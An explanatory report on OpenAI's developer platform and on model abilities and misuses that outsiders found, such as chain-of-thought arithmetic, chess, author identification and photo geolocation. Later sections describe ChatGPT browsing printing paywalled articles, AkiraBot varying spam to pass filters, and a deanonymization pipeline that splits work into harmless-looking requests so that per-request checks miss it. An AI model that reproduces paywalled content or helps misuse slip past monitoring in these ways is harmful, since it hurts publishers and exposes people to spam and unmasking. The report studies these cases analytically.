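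ChatGPT's audience had grown greatly in the meantime. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) reports the 2023 and 2025 figures from Altman's keynote, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the 2026 figure.

| | 2023 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weekly ChatGPT users** | 100 million | Over 800 million | 1.2 billion |
| **Developers** | 2 million a week | 4 million in total | – |
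| **API tokens per minute** | 200 million | 6 billion | – |

The two developer counts measure different things. The 2023 figure covers people active in a given week, while OpenAI (2025) describes the later one as everyone who has built with its products. API traffic is a better measure of growth. Between 2023 and 2025, the text passing through the API grew thirtyfold while ChatGPT's users grew eightfold, so the older business of putting models inside other people's software grew even faster than the chatbot's audience.

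The 1.2 billion figure is for all ChatGPT users, and the number who use a plugin in a given week must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Early impressions of the 2026 products were mixed. OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working when the user is away, on the same day as extensions. Dan Shipper of the technology publication Every used them for several days and found them useful enough to become a habit but too buggy to recommend (*Vibe Check*, Shipper 2026). Messages went missing, permissions failed, and the agent often could not connect to ChatGPT's built-in browser. Both Shipper and the agent got confused about whether the agent should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation.

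Shipper was testing OpenAI's own agent, so this is only indirect evidence about outside developers' extensions. But dots use the same connected apps, and trouble with permissions and connections would affect those too.

### What developers get, and what they give up

A plugin costs about the same to build whether it can reach a thousand people or a billion. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand tried a particular plugin each week, it would have 100,000 weekly users with the 2023 audience and 1.2 million with the 2026 audience. OpenAI emphasizes this reach when it courts developers. *OpenAI Debuts Features That Make ChatGPT More Like an OS* (Parisi, 2025) quotes its pitch that they could "reach over 800 million ChatGPT users at just the right time".

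In theory, users attract developers, whose products make the chatbot more useful and so attract more users. Economists call this an indirect network effect, and it can make a leading platform very hard for competitors to catch up with.

ChatGPT offers much better evidence for the first half of the loop than for the second. Its audience grew from 100 million to 800 million in a period when OpenAI closed plugins and had not yet launched apps. Custom GPTs were available, but most people probably came for the chatbot itself. If so, OpenAI can be strict with outside developers because it doesn't yet depend on them as Apple depends on the makers of iPhone apps.

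The most important thing it controls is probably which plugins people see. There are thousands of them, so a suggestion in the middle of a conversation is worth far more than a directory listing. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) compared these suggestions to sponsored results on Google and Amazon. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* describe the suggestions as a reward for plugins that prove useful and satisfy their users. The guidelines don't mention payment or explain how OpenAI measures usefulness or satisfaction.

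Developers have few ways to influence which plugin gets the customer. OpenAI prohibits tool descriptions that tell ChatGPT to prefer a tool over its rivals, as well as tool names such as `pick_me` and `best`. The ban protects users and honest competitors, but it also leaves OpenAI with most of the power over the choice.

The rules on money are also strict. A plugin may sell physical goods, usually by sending the buyer to the seller's website, but it may not sell subscriptions or other digital products, or carry advertisements. People who already pay for a service can sign in and use it. If they need a more expensive plan, the plugin can tell them so and link to an information page, but not to a checkout. Developers also may not charge more for using a service through ChatGPT or offer a worse version of it there.

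These terms suit a company like Spotify, which already has subscribers and wants to reach them in one more place. They are much harder on a developer whose only product is a plugin, who must first find and charge customers somewhere else. When OpenAI launched apps in 2025, Altman said the company would share plans for making money from them. A year later, Infobae noted, it had announced no system like Apple's or Google's for collecting payments or sharing revenue. So developers pay no commission for now, but they must invest without knowing the future terms.

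The rules may not apply equally to everyone. The guidelines prohibit plugins that execute cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades, yet OpenAI has a help page with advice for people who trade through the Coinbase plugin. OpenAI may have made an exception for a large partner, or one of the two pages may be out of date.

OpenAI also competes with the companies on its platform, which worried developers from the start. According to Tech Newsday's *Altman addresses concerns and challenges of AI* (2023), developers at the 2023 meeting with Altman feared that OpenAI would launch products that undercut their own, and Altman tried to reassure them.

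The September 2026 conference suggests that they were right to worry. OpenAI introduced its own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper said were meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. On the same day, it presented Notion as a partner in "Sign in with ChatGPT", a feature that lets people use their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' apps. Notion benefits because its customers can use AI capacity they have already paid for, but OpenAI now also sells a rival to Notion's main product.

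The owner's version has advantages that an outsider would struggle to match. Shipper found that edits appeared very slowly when an agent worked in Google Docs through a browser, but without that delay in OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI can also learn more easily what people want. The creator of a custom GPT cannot read its users' conversations, which protects their privacy, but OpenAI hosts those conversations and can presumably see which kinds of request are common.

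Developers face another risk because, under the guidelines, plugins should offer something ChatGPT doesn't already do by itself. If OpenAI builds a popular plugin's main feature into ChatGPT, the plugin loses its advantage and may no longer qualify for the directory.

### Other companies' routes

Anthropic started with the standard, MCP. It gave up control of the format by opening it to competitors, but kept control of its own directory.

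Google and Microsoft already had products with huge numbers of users. Microsoft licensed GPT-3 from OpenAI in September 2020 for its own products and services, which allowed it to add a language model to software people already had, years before ChatGPT began to host other developers' software. Google's connected apps for Gemini work in basically the same way as ChatGPT's.

Competition between these companies gives developers some protection. MCP lets a business that loses its place in one directory use its work elsewhere. OpenAI publishes a guide to converting plugins made for Anthropic's Claude Code, which shows that it wants to attract developers from its rival. The protection is weaker for extensions, because their screens and forms rely partly on features specific to ChatGPT. A developer who puts more work into them has more to rebuild when moving elsewhere.

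## Which abilities and uses came to light only after outsiders had access?

Outside developers kept discovering abilities and uses of OpenAI's models that the company had not planned for. Sometimes the model could already do a task with text alone, but nobody had prompted it in the right way. Researchers call drawing out such a latent ability "elicitation". Other abilities existed only when the model was connected to a tool. In other cases, people put a familiar ability to a use OpenAI had not expected.

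Stories like these need checking, because the chatbot's developer may have had more warning than they imply, and a good demonstration often looks less impressive once someone measures the ability.

### Web pages from GPT-3

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI began inviting people from the waiting list for its GPT-3 API. Sharif Shameem, an early tester, gave the model a plain-English description of a website layout and got back code, which Shameem's app displayed as a page. Shameem soon had it writing small working apps in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a roundup from that first month, includes two similar projects. Harley Turan generated pieces of web pages from variable names, and Sonny Lazuardi built a generator into the design program Figma. All three worked by sending text to the API and reading the replies.

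OpenAI had wanted to see how developers would use GPT-3 to process language. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, said in 2021 that the programming demos had most captured people's imaginations. "We didn't make the model to be good at coding at all," he said in a presentation covered in TechTalks' *What to expect from OpenAI's Codex API*.

OpenAI then trained Codex, a descendant of GPT-3, to be good at coding, using ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code. OpenAI and GitHub used Codex in Copilot, a programming assistant, and a month later OpenAI offered the model through the API. According to TechTalks, Codex's accuracy on coding tasks was 37%, compared with zero for GPT-3.

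GPT-3's score of zero is odd, since people had just watched it write code. The figures appear to come from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI marked by running each program the model wrote. A program fails the test if it returns the wrong answer, whereas a web page with small errors can still look right. The testers could also choose which attempts to post. So GPT-3 had only a weak ability to write code, and most of the skill people associate with Codex came from the extra training.

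OpenAI had some early signs that people would use its models for programming. One use reported at the API's launch was turning English into Unix commands, which is already a simple kind of programming, and testers showed that people wanted to take it much further. *Language & Coding Creativity* (Murati, 2022) gives the example of someone with no web-building experience who asks for a header image of an oak tree and gets working HTML in seconds. Murati, an OpenAI executive, described more advanced programming as the next stage. Software development now dominates the MCP tool downloads that Stein counted.

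### Arithmetic in steps

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 had done poorly at arithmetic such as multiplication. In July 2020, users of the API and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a version that ran on GPT-3, found that the model began to get answers right when they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces the technique to these users and says several research groups later rediscovered it.

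Writing out the steps helps because the model can use its own text as working memory. It also makes each step easier, which matters because errors compound across steps, as they do in a chain of tool calls. In Gwern's example, increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from about 60% to 95%.

Academic researchers called the method "scratchpad" and then "chain-of-thought" prompting. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and suggests that reliable evaluation before a model's release may be impossible. The 19-month figure is a little misleading, because users found the method in only weeks, and most of the delay was in getting from hobbyists' forums to a formal study. But the case supports the concern about evaluation, because OpenAI had tested this exact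 ability and recorded a failure, and the same model did better when people with no special access changed the wording.

The early evidence was hard to interpret. A player who guides a dialogue can do part of the reasoning without noticing, and some people who tried to repeat other users' impressive results got much worse ones. AI Dungeon probably also added its own text to what players wrote, so players could not be sure what the model had received.

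Later research confirmed the effect but found limits to it. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues with the subtitle "Chain-of-thought helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning". Another, by Liu and colleagues, reports that chain-of-thought can reduce performance on tasks where thinking also makes people do worse. The effect also seemed to need a large model, with a threshold that Gwern puts at about 80 billion weights. GPT-3 was well above that, but GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion, so OpenAI could not have discovered the effect in its previous model.

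By 2023 developers routinely trained models on worked steps like these. Current reasoning models write them without any special prompt.

### Chess

For much of 2023, people posted funny videos of ChatGPT making illegal chess moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that bad prompts were partly to blame, and that with a better one it played at a rating of around 1000 Elo. (On the Elo scale, a player who is 200 points stronger should score about three points out of every four.)

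The programmer Grant Slatton could not get GPT-4 to play chess well. Even with descriptions of the board and long instructions, it lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead. OpenAI then released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of chatting, to anyone with an API account. On September 18, 2023, Slatton (2023) reported that the new model played at around 1800 Elo, beat one level of the chess engine Stockfish and lost respectably to the next.

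*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) shows that a language model could play chess with little prompting. Carlini gave the model the start of an ordinary game record, with a header saying that Garry Kasparov was playing Magnus Carlsen, followed by the moves so far. The most likely continuation of this text is the next move. After `1. e4`, the model wrote `e5`, a standard reply. Over a few thousand moves, it made no illegal moves.

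Carlini also found clear signs that the model was continuing a document rather than trying to win. When White brought out the king on the second move, a well-known joke, the model replied with the same terrible move, as human players often do. Carlini then took positions from real games and reached them through different sequences of legal moves that no sensible players would choose. The model was only half as good at finding the right move after these sequences, though they would have made no difference to an ordinary chess engine.

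The rating held up fairly well. Slatton's post prompted Acher's more systematic *Debunking the Chessboard*, and *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites Acher's estimate as about 1750. But the skill did not extend to language models in general. *Rauno's Shortform* discusses a 2024 test of 13 models against Stockfish in which only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stood out. In another set of games, GPT-4 lost to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct some of the time because it proposed illegal moves, so the gap between the two was partly due to format.

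The model's skill at chess was probably not a complete surprise to everyone at OpenAI. In a December 2023 paper quoted by Willison (2024), the company disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in this same notation, and that someone had selected only games between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI did not say whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on the same data, but that would explain much of its skill.

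Tests of later models give very different numbers, partly because each uses its own rules and scale:

| Model | Test | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Slatton and Acher, 2023 | About 1750–1800 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | *LLM CHESS* (2025) | About 758 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | *Game Arena* (2026), internal scale | 1325 |
| OpenAI's Sol | *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Lichess scale | Under 2100 |
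| Google's Gemini | The same 2026 test | Under 2250 |

The last two figures come from the models' distance behind QUEEN, a language model trained specially for chess, which reached 2697. General models have probably overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the 2023 model, by now. In between, a much more capable model could still score like a beginner at chess, so one low score does not establish the limit of what a model can do.

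### Naming the author of a text

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026 she gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from a column about a television series, and it named her. ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) describes her search for an innocent explanation. Claude still named her when she used a private mode with memory off, when a friend repeated the test on his computer, and when she sent the text through the API.

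Opus 4.7 also recognised a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify part of a fantasy novel. Its explanations were often nonsense, so they were poor evidence of how it recognised the texts.

Stevens (2026), who claims only a very minor internet presence, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are*, and Claude reliably identified Stevens too. This counts against one reader's suggestion that Claude might have named Piper because it had learned from the web that she liked to play this guessing game.

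A much larger test followed in November, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). Models had to identify the author of a single text without web search, a list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been published, so the model could not have memorised them. It also named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, and at least one author of 46% of scientific preprints that appeared after its training data ended.

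When Piper tested Claude on her friends' writing, it could not name those who published little under their own names, although it sometimes guessed someone else in their social circle. In the larger test, Opus 5.5 likewise failed to name the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers. More reasoning helped most when the model had only slight knowledge of the writer. For Reddit users that Fable 5.2 rated "a little familiar", accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

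These models are newer than Opus 4.7, so the figures don't show how well it identified writers in April, but they do show that Piper's result was not a fluke of one writer or one account. It is less clear what Anthropic had expected. Piper found that Claude was reluctant to say who wrote a college application, which suggests some caution about naming private people, but not that the company knew how well the model could identify them.

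In a related case, the literary magazine Granta was accused in May 2026 of publishing an AI-written story and responded by asking Claude whether AI had written it. Many people mocked the magazine, and they had good reason, because earlier research had found models bad at detecting AI writing. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged the source of both the prose and the ideas in only 27% of texts, while the best current models did so in 91%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Here the ability was new, so testing older models would not have revealed it even with a perfect prompt.

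### Loops, laboratories and photographs

All of these abilities needed only text. In spring 2023, programmers with ordinary API access began building systems that did more by running GPT-4 in a loop. AutoGPT, the best-known example, took a goal from the user and kept the cycle of calls and results going, so the model could search the web, save a file and write a report with little further help.

The basic idea was unlikely to surprise OpenAI, which had trained WebGPT to browse in a loop in 2021. Yao and colleagues had also published ReAct in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists web browsing and coding assistance among the uses of language models, and describes evaluation and adversarial testing of GPT-4 since it finished training in August 2022. AutoGPT's users added a willingness to let the loop run for a long time on almost any goal.

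AutoGPT's reliance on long runs of steps was a weakness, because errors compound. Its popularity was therefore better evidence of what people wanted from agents than of what GPT-4 could do. Later models were good enough to make agents like it useful.

In the same year, chemists built Coscientist, which had a narrower purpose. They connected GPT-4 to search, code execution and the software that controlled laboratory equipment, and the system planned and ran chemical experiments. GPT-4 alone could have written a procedure, but a person would have had to carry it out. A few successful experiments show that such a system can work, but not how often it would succeed with unfamiliar chemistry.

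People found an ability that is harder to classify when OpenAI released o3 in 2025. This reasoning model could often work out where a holiday photograph was taken. It wrote code to crop the picture and enlarge small details, such as a distant sign, then used them to narrow down the place. In the title of his post about it, which Gwern also lists, Willison called the experience "surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining".

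OpenAI had deliberately given the model a code tool that let it zoom in on photographs, but it was surprising how well this worked for finding places. A model can recognise many landscapes and buildings from the whole picture, so the tool may have been essential for some photographs and nearly irrelevant for others. Testing the model on the same photographs with the tool switched off would show which ones needed it.

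*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) is a clearer example of combining models with other software. It used ordinary model APIs and software that searches for similar texts to link pseudonymous accounts to real people or to each other. The system outperformed older methods, and it could use facts that people had let slip in their posts, even if those facts weren't in the model's training data. Someone whose prose no model would recognise might still mention a home town, a job and an unusual hobby, and a search could connect the three to a name.

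The researchers doubt that model companies can block attempts to identify people this way. The system divides the job into summarising, searching and ranking, and each request looks harmless. A company that checks requests only one at a time might never notice the attempt.

### Paywalls and spam

In July 2023 OpenAI paused ChatGPT's browsing feature, which it was testing with paying subscribers. OpenAI had hoped the feature would be most useful for current events, because the model's training data stopped in 2021. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pauses ChatGPT's 'Browse With Bing' as Users Bypass Paywalls* (2023) reports that subscribers had found that ChatGPT would sometimes print the full text of a paywalled article if they asked for it.

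OpenAI switched the feature off on July 3. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023) quotes its explanation that the feature could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want". OpenAI had limited its earlier browsing plugin to fetching pages. That limit protected websites from unwanted actions but did not prevent this problem, which came from reading pages.

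OpenAI could have learned of the problem from its close partner Microsoft, which had foreseen it. *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023) reports that, according to the head of Microsoft's Bing, Bing's own chatbot already had a mechanism to stop paywalled text from leaking, provided the publisher had marked it. *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that browsing returned in late September. OpenAI never published how often the feature had revealed paywalled articles, so there is no way to tell whether "occasionally" was a fair description.

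OpenAI has been more open about its wrong guesses on misuse. Before it launched the GPT-3 API, it was especially worried about disinformation, and it designed its rules and monitoring around the risks it expected. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had since stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be.

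OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because earlier propaganda campaigns had employed people to write long, misleading articles. In a pilot study, these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

The original fear may still have been right. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of its cases, and a spammer who sends the same advertisement thousands of times is probably easier to catch than a careful propagandist. The Decoder describes later influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, including some linked to China and a German-language one that attacked NATO and promoted the German party AfD. OpenAI judged the German-language campaign's overall reach to be limited.

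Spam and fraud have continued too. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, which used OpenAI's API to write a different message for each website to get past spam filters. OpenAI closed the account only after an outside security firm reported it, four months into the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that found American men in their forties by replying to their posts about golf. Such scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less like a non-native speaker's. These uses relied on an ordinary model ability, writing fluent and varied text, which OpenAI had been selling all along.

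### Which cases hold up?

People are more likely to write about an experiment that worked than one that failed. If a trick works one time in twenty and twenty people each try it once, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a success to post. Nobody knows how many ideas GPT-3's early users tried and abandoned. Slatton and Piper were unusual in publishing their failures as well as their successes.

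Companies also rarely publish what they expect a model to be unable to do. Outsiders often infer that an ability surprised a company just because the company hadn't mentioned it before. A direct admission, like Brockman's about coding or OpenAI's about spam, is much better evidence.

By these standards, step-by-step arithmetic is the strongest case of a latent ability, because OpenAI had published a poor result and users improved on it with the same model. The ability to name a text's author is the best measured, but there is weaker evidence about what the model's maker knew. The chess result is also real, though it doesn't support a general claim about language models in 2023. GPT-3's web pages are better evidence that users discovered a market than that they discovered a strong hidden skill.

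Among the combinations, linking anonymous accounts has the strongest evidence, because the researchers compared their system with older methods. Coscientist also did something GPT-4 could not have done alone, although on a small scale. The claim that AutoGPT surprised OpenAI doesn't hold up. The photo-location case is unsettled because no comparison separates the tool's contribution from the model's.

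Measurement matters less for the unexpected uses, since one subscriber reading a paywalled article is enough to show that it can happen. OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to suspend browsing, but Microsoft's safeguard suggests that the problem could have been foreseen. The 2022 misuse report is stronger evidence of unforeseen use, because OpenAI had built its defences around a different threat and then had to change them.

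## Why do outside developers find what the maker missed?

The company that makes a model knows far more about it than an outside developer does. Its staff know what went into the training data, can retrain the model, and work with it for months before the public gets it. Yet players of a text adventure game got GPT-3 to do arithmetic that OpenAI had recorded it getting wrong.

Outside developers may find what the maker missed for four reasons: there are more of them, the best of their many attempts should beat the best of the maker's few, they know their own needs, and some technologies are unusually easy to build on. All four could be true at once, but they predict slightly different things, so each can be checked separately.

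### What the maker can predict

A company can forecast quite well how a larger model will do on average. The model's loss on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve as the company adds computing power, data and weights. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed this with three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. The paper compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day.

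Some of the suddenness may come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer counts only if all three of its digits are right, and a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 20% to 43% to 93%. Its accuracy on whole answers then goes from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, which looks like a leap. But a company that tracks only whole answers would still be surprised.

Even a finished model can surprise its maker, because it accepts any text. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, asked language models to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would commit another crime. They believed nobody should use a language model for this, so it was a good example of an ability that nobody had aimed for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. The language model was also racially biased. When the prompt gave the defendant's race, it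 wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with a ratio of 1.92 for COMPAS.

An accuracy of 63% is not impressive, and here the maker's staff made the discovery without outside help once they had thought of the question. The hard part is thinking of the right input. Ganguli and colleagues write that some abilities "may be unknown until an input happens to be provided" that draws them out.

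### Many people trying different things

Suppose each person has the same small probability *p* of trying a particular use, and people choose what to try independently of one another. The probability that at least one of *N* people tries it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying a particular use, the chance that at least one of a hundred testers will try it is about 0.1%. With a million developers, the chance is 99.995%.

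Professional testers try more things than ordinary developers, so their *p* should be higher. But for a hundred testers to have a 99% chance of finding a particular use, each would need a *p* of about 4.5%, or 4,500 times the developers' figure. A *p* that high is plausible for a use on the testers' list, but much less plausible for one that nobody at the company has imagined.

The formula overstates the chance of discovery in two ways. First, a person who tries something must also notice that it worked and tell others. If only one in a hundred of those who try it does both, the chance that any of a million developers makes the use known falls to 9.5%. Second, developers copy one another, which has a similar effect. If they come in groups of a hundred who all follow the same tutorial and try the same things, a million of them count as only 10,000.

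Step-by-step arithmetic fits this explanation well. The players had no special knowledge of mathematics or of GPT-3, but there were a lot of them and they typed all sorts of things. Ganguli and colleagues point out that AI Dungeon's developers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, yet players could steer it to any topic. This made every player a potential tester of the whole model.

### The best of many attempts

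Outsiders also compete to do the same thing well. Suppose that several developers build a tool for summarising contracts, and that the quality of their attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected quality of the best attempt rises with the number of attempts, but slowly:

| People or attempts | Chance that someone tries a 1-in-100,000 use | Expected best attempt, in standard deviations above average |
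|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 4.9 |

If the number of people grows from 100 to a million, someone is about a thousand times as likely to find the unusual use, while the best contract tool improves by less than two and a half standard deviations. A crowd's advantage should therefore be much larger in finding unusual uses than in perfecting obvious ones.

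Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, value designs using the same quantity, Q(*k*), the expected best outcome of *k* attempts run in parallel. They treat it as the value of an option, a right that its owner doesn't have to use. Someone who can wait for the results and keep only the best design benefits from good surprises and can ignore most bad ones. This works best when a system is modular, so that one part can be replaced without redesigning the rest. A model API is modular in this sense because a developer can try a new contract tool without asking OpenAI to change the model, and if the tool fails, nobody else's product breaks.

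In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002), Clark and Baldwin add the cost of the experiments. Suppose one standard deviation of quality is worth $100,000 and each attempt costs $5,000. A company paying for its own attempts should stop after about ten, because the eleventh would add less than it costs. If outsiders pay, the company can have a thousand attempts for free, and the best will be worth about $170,000 more than the best of ten. The outsiders will have spent $5 million in total. The platform benefits, but it's a bad deal for the average developer unless each attempt also solves a problem of the developer's own or the best one sells to many people.

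Similar attempts help less than independent ones. If any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, the figures in the last column are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 they halve, and a thousand attempts do about as well as twelve independent ones. Attempts could easily be that similar when developers use the same model, read the same advice and copy the same successful product. The management researchers Pil and Cohen argue that modular design makes imitation easier, because a competitor can more easily see which part produces which result. A good prompt is even easier to imitate, because anyone who has it can paste it.

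However, the bell curve may understate the benefit of a large crowd of developers. Software sales are usually very uneven, with a few huge successes and many failures. Under some distributions of that kind, a hundred times as many attempts make the best one ten times as valuable.

### Needs the maker cannot see

The coverage formula uses the same *p* for everyone, but some people are far more likely than others to try a given use. One person with a 50% chance of trying it adds as much to coverage as 69,000 people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. So it matters a great deal whether the people who most need a use have access to the model.

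Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls such people lead users. They have a need before most of the market does, and expect to gain a lot from meeting it. *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* (von Hippel, 1995) argues that information about needs is often "sticky", meaning that it is very costly or impossible to transfer, so a manufacturer can't always learn it by asking. Needs also change as people learn. A clerk at a travel site might discover only after a week with a drafting tool that the main problem is customers who booked through a third party. By the time the clerk explained this to the model's maker, the problem might have changed again.

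Zittrain retells one of von Hippel's examples, in which farmers tied a bicycle-like contraption to plastic pipes to make a portable irrigation system that manufacturers later improved. Zittrain's own example is Peter Tattam, an amateur programmer in Tasmania who saw the value of adding internet support to Windows before Microsoft did.

Among the discoveries made with language models, Coscientist is the clearest example of one that depended on local knowledge, because its builders were chemists who knew which experiments they wanted and had the equipment. Kelsey Piper's test also depended on something the maker lacked, her own unpublished writing. Local knowledge can't explain GPT-3's web pages, because OpenAI employed plenty of programmers, who had as much reason as anyone to want a machine that wrote code, and the demand still came as a surprise. The number and variety of people trying the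 API probably explain that case.

### Technologies that invite tinkering

Generativity, Zittrain's term for a system's capacity for unanticipated change, is the most general of the four explanations. It is also close to circular, because it explains a technology's surprises by its capacity for surprises. *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (Internet Governance Project, 2008) makes a related complaint, that the concept is too poorly defined to guide policy. It notes that Zittrain sometimes treats generativity as a property of the tools themselves, and even ranks things like hammers and duct tape in a table.

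The five factors behind the definition are more useful:

- **Leverage:** how much easier the technology makes a hard job
- **Adaptability:** how many kinds of use people can turn it to
- **Ease of mastery:** how quickly newcomers learn to use and change it
- **Accessibility:** how easily people can get hold of it
- **Transferability:** how easily one person's improvement reaches others

These qualities map fairly well onto the earlier arithmetic. Accessibility and ease of mastery raise the number of people trying things, adaptability raises the number of uses to find, and transferability lets one discovery reach everybody. Language models do very well on most of them. People can program one in plain English, and the trick of asking a model to do arithmetic in steps could spread in a forum post.

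Telephones show how much the maker's permission matters. AT&T, which had a monopoly in the United States, long barred other companies' devices from its network. After the law forced AT&T to allow them, outsiders brought answering machines and then modems, which let a network built for conversation carry data over the wires it already had.

Outside developers can still surprise the maker through an API, but they have much less freedom than they had on a personal computer, because the maker can refuse an account, change the model or close a product. Zittrain had already raised this problem with applications built on Google and Facebook, which those companies could monitor and eliminate centrally.

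### Evidence from handheld computers

The best measurements of what happens when a platform gains developers come from software for older handheld computers, such as the Palm. In *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?*, Boudreau (2012) used sales records from the online shop that handled most of the trade in this software. Excluding items such as music and e-books, the data covered 28,960 titles by 5,973 producers on eight platforms, from November 1999 to December 2004.

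A booming platform attracts both developers and products, so simply counting them would be misleading. Boudreau therefore used changes in the wider American software job market, which pushed people into or out of handheld software for reasons unrelated to the handhelds. A $1,000 rise in average software wages went with about nine fewer producers per platform.

Each additional producer added about 1.5 varieties of software, and this hardly changed as platforms grew. This supports the coverage argument less than it seems to, because Boudreau counted varieties by adding up the number of genres in which each producer sold something. A new producer selling yet another calculator counted as a new variety. The result shows that producers stayed specialised as their numbers grew, but not how many of their programs did something new.

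Titles from producers who arrived later sold much less, and on the three leading platforms no late entrant had a title in the top 100 by sales. If the quality of all producers' titles had come from the same distribution, latecomers would have held a share of the top places roughly in line with their numbers. Sales alone don't show whether the most capable developers came first or early products had advantages that a better newcomer could not overcome. Either way, the thousandth developer added less than the best-of-*n* formula implies.

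Crowding also affected how hard producers worked. When more producers entered a genre, those already in it took longer to release new versions. More producers in other genres seemed to speed up releases, presumably because a wider choice of software attracted more customers, but this effect was small and not statistically significant in the strictest test. On average, extra producers slowed the others down, so as the crowd grew, innovation relied more on variety and less on any one developer's effort.

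Boudreau's earlier study of hardware, *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, covered 21 handheld systems from 1990 to 2004. Giving outside firms more access made the development of new devices up to five times as fast, depending on how much access they got and how. But another of these studies, *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, found that systemic innovations, which require changes to many parts at once, did better under tight, integrated control.

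Something similar happened with GPT-3. Outsiders could show that people wanted a model that wrote code, but only OpenAI could retrain the model to do it well. However, writing a program for a handheld took weeks or months, while trying a new prompt takes a minute, so each person using a model can make many more attempts.

### How discoveries get back to the maker

Von Hippel describes a common sequence. Users come up with an idea before there is much demand, show that it works, and attract others. Companies then refine it and sell it. With language models, this sequence can become a loop. The maker learns from API requests what people want and where the model fails, then trains the next model on those tasks or builds a product for them. The improved model makes further uses practical.

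This cycle has happened more than once in programming, from the GPT-3 demonstrations to Codex and Copilot, and then to models that call their tools from programs they write. Step-by-step reasoning developed in a similar way.

How well the loop works depends on what the maker can see. When the travel site sends a customer's email to a model, the model's maker receives the draft reply and the whole context, including any tool results. It can count these requests and link them to the travel site's account.

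The maker doesn't see whether the clerk sends the draft unchanged, rewrites it or deletes it, or how the customer reacts. It also can't see the rest of the travel site's software, or the attempts the site's engineers made with a competitor's model. If the engineers gave up after a week of poor answers, the API's records would show only a few hundred requests before they stopped. Contracts and privacy rules may also restrict what the maker can read or use for training.

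The volume of requests also makes unexpected uses hard to spot. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, and roughly 20 million people would have to read without a break to keep up. Software can sort the requests, but it has no category for a use that nobody has imagined, so sorting works best for common requests and obvious failures. The maker may learn of a rare discovery from a blog post before finding it in its own records. With open weights, the maker depends entirely on such posts, because people who run their own copies send it no data.

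### Could the maker do the searching?

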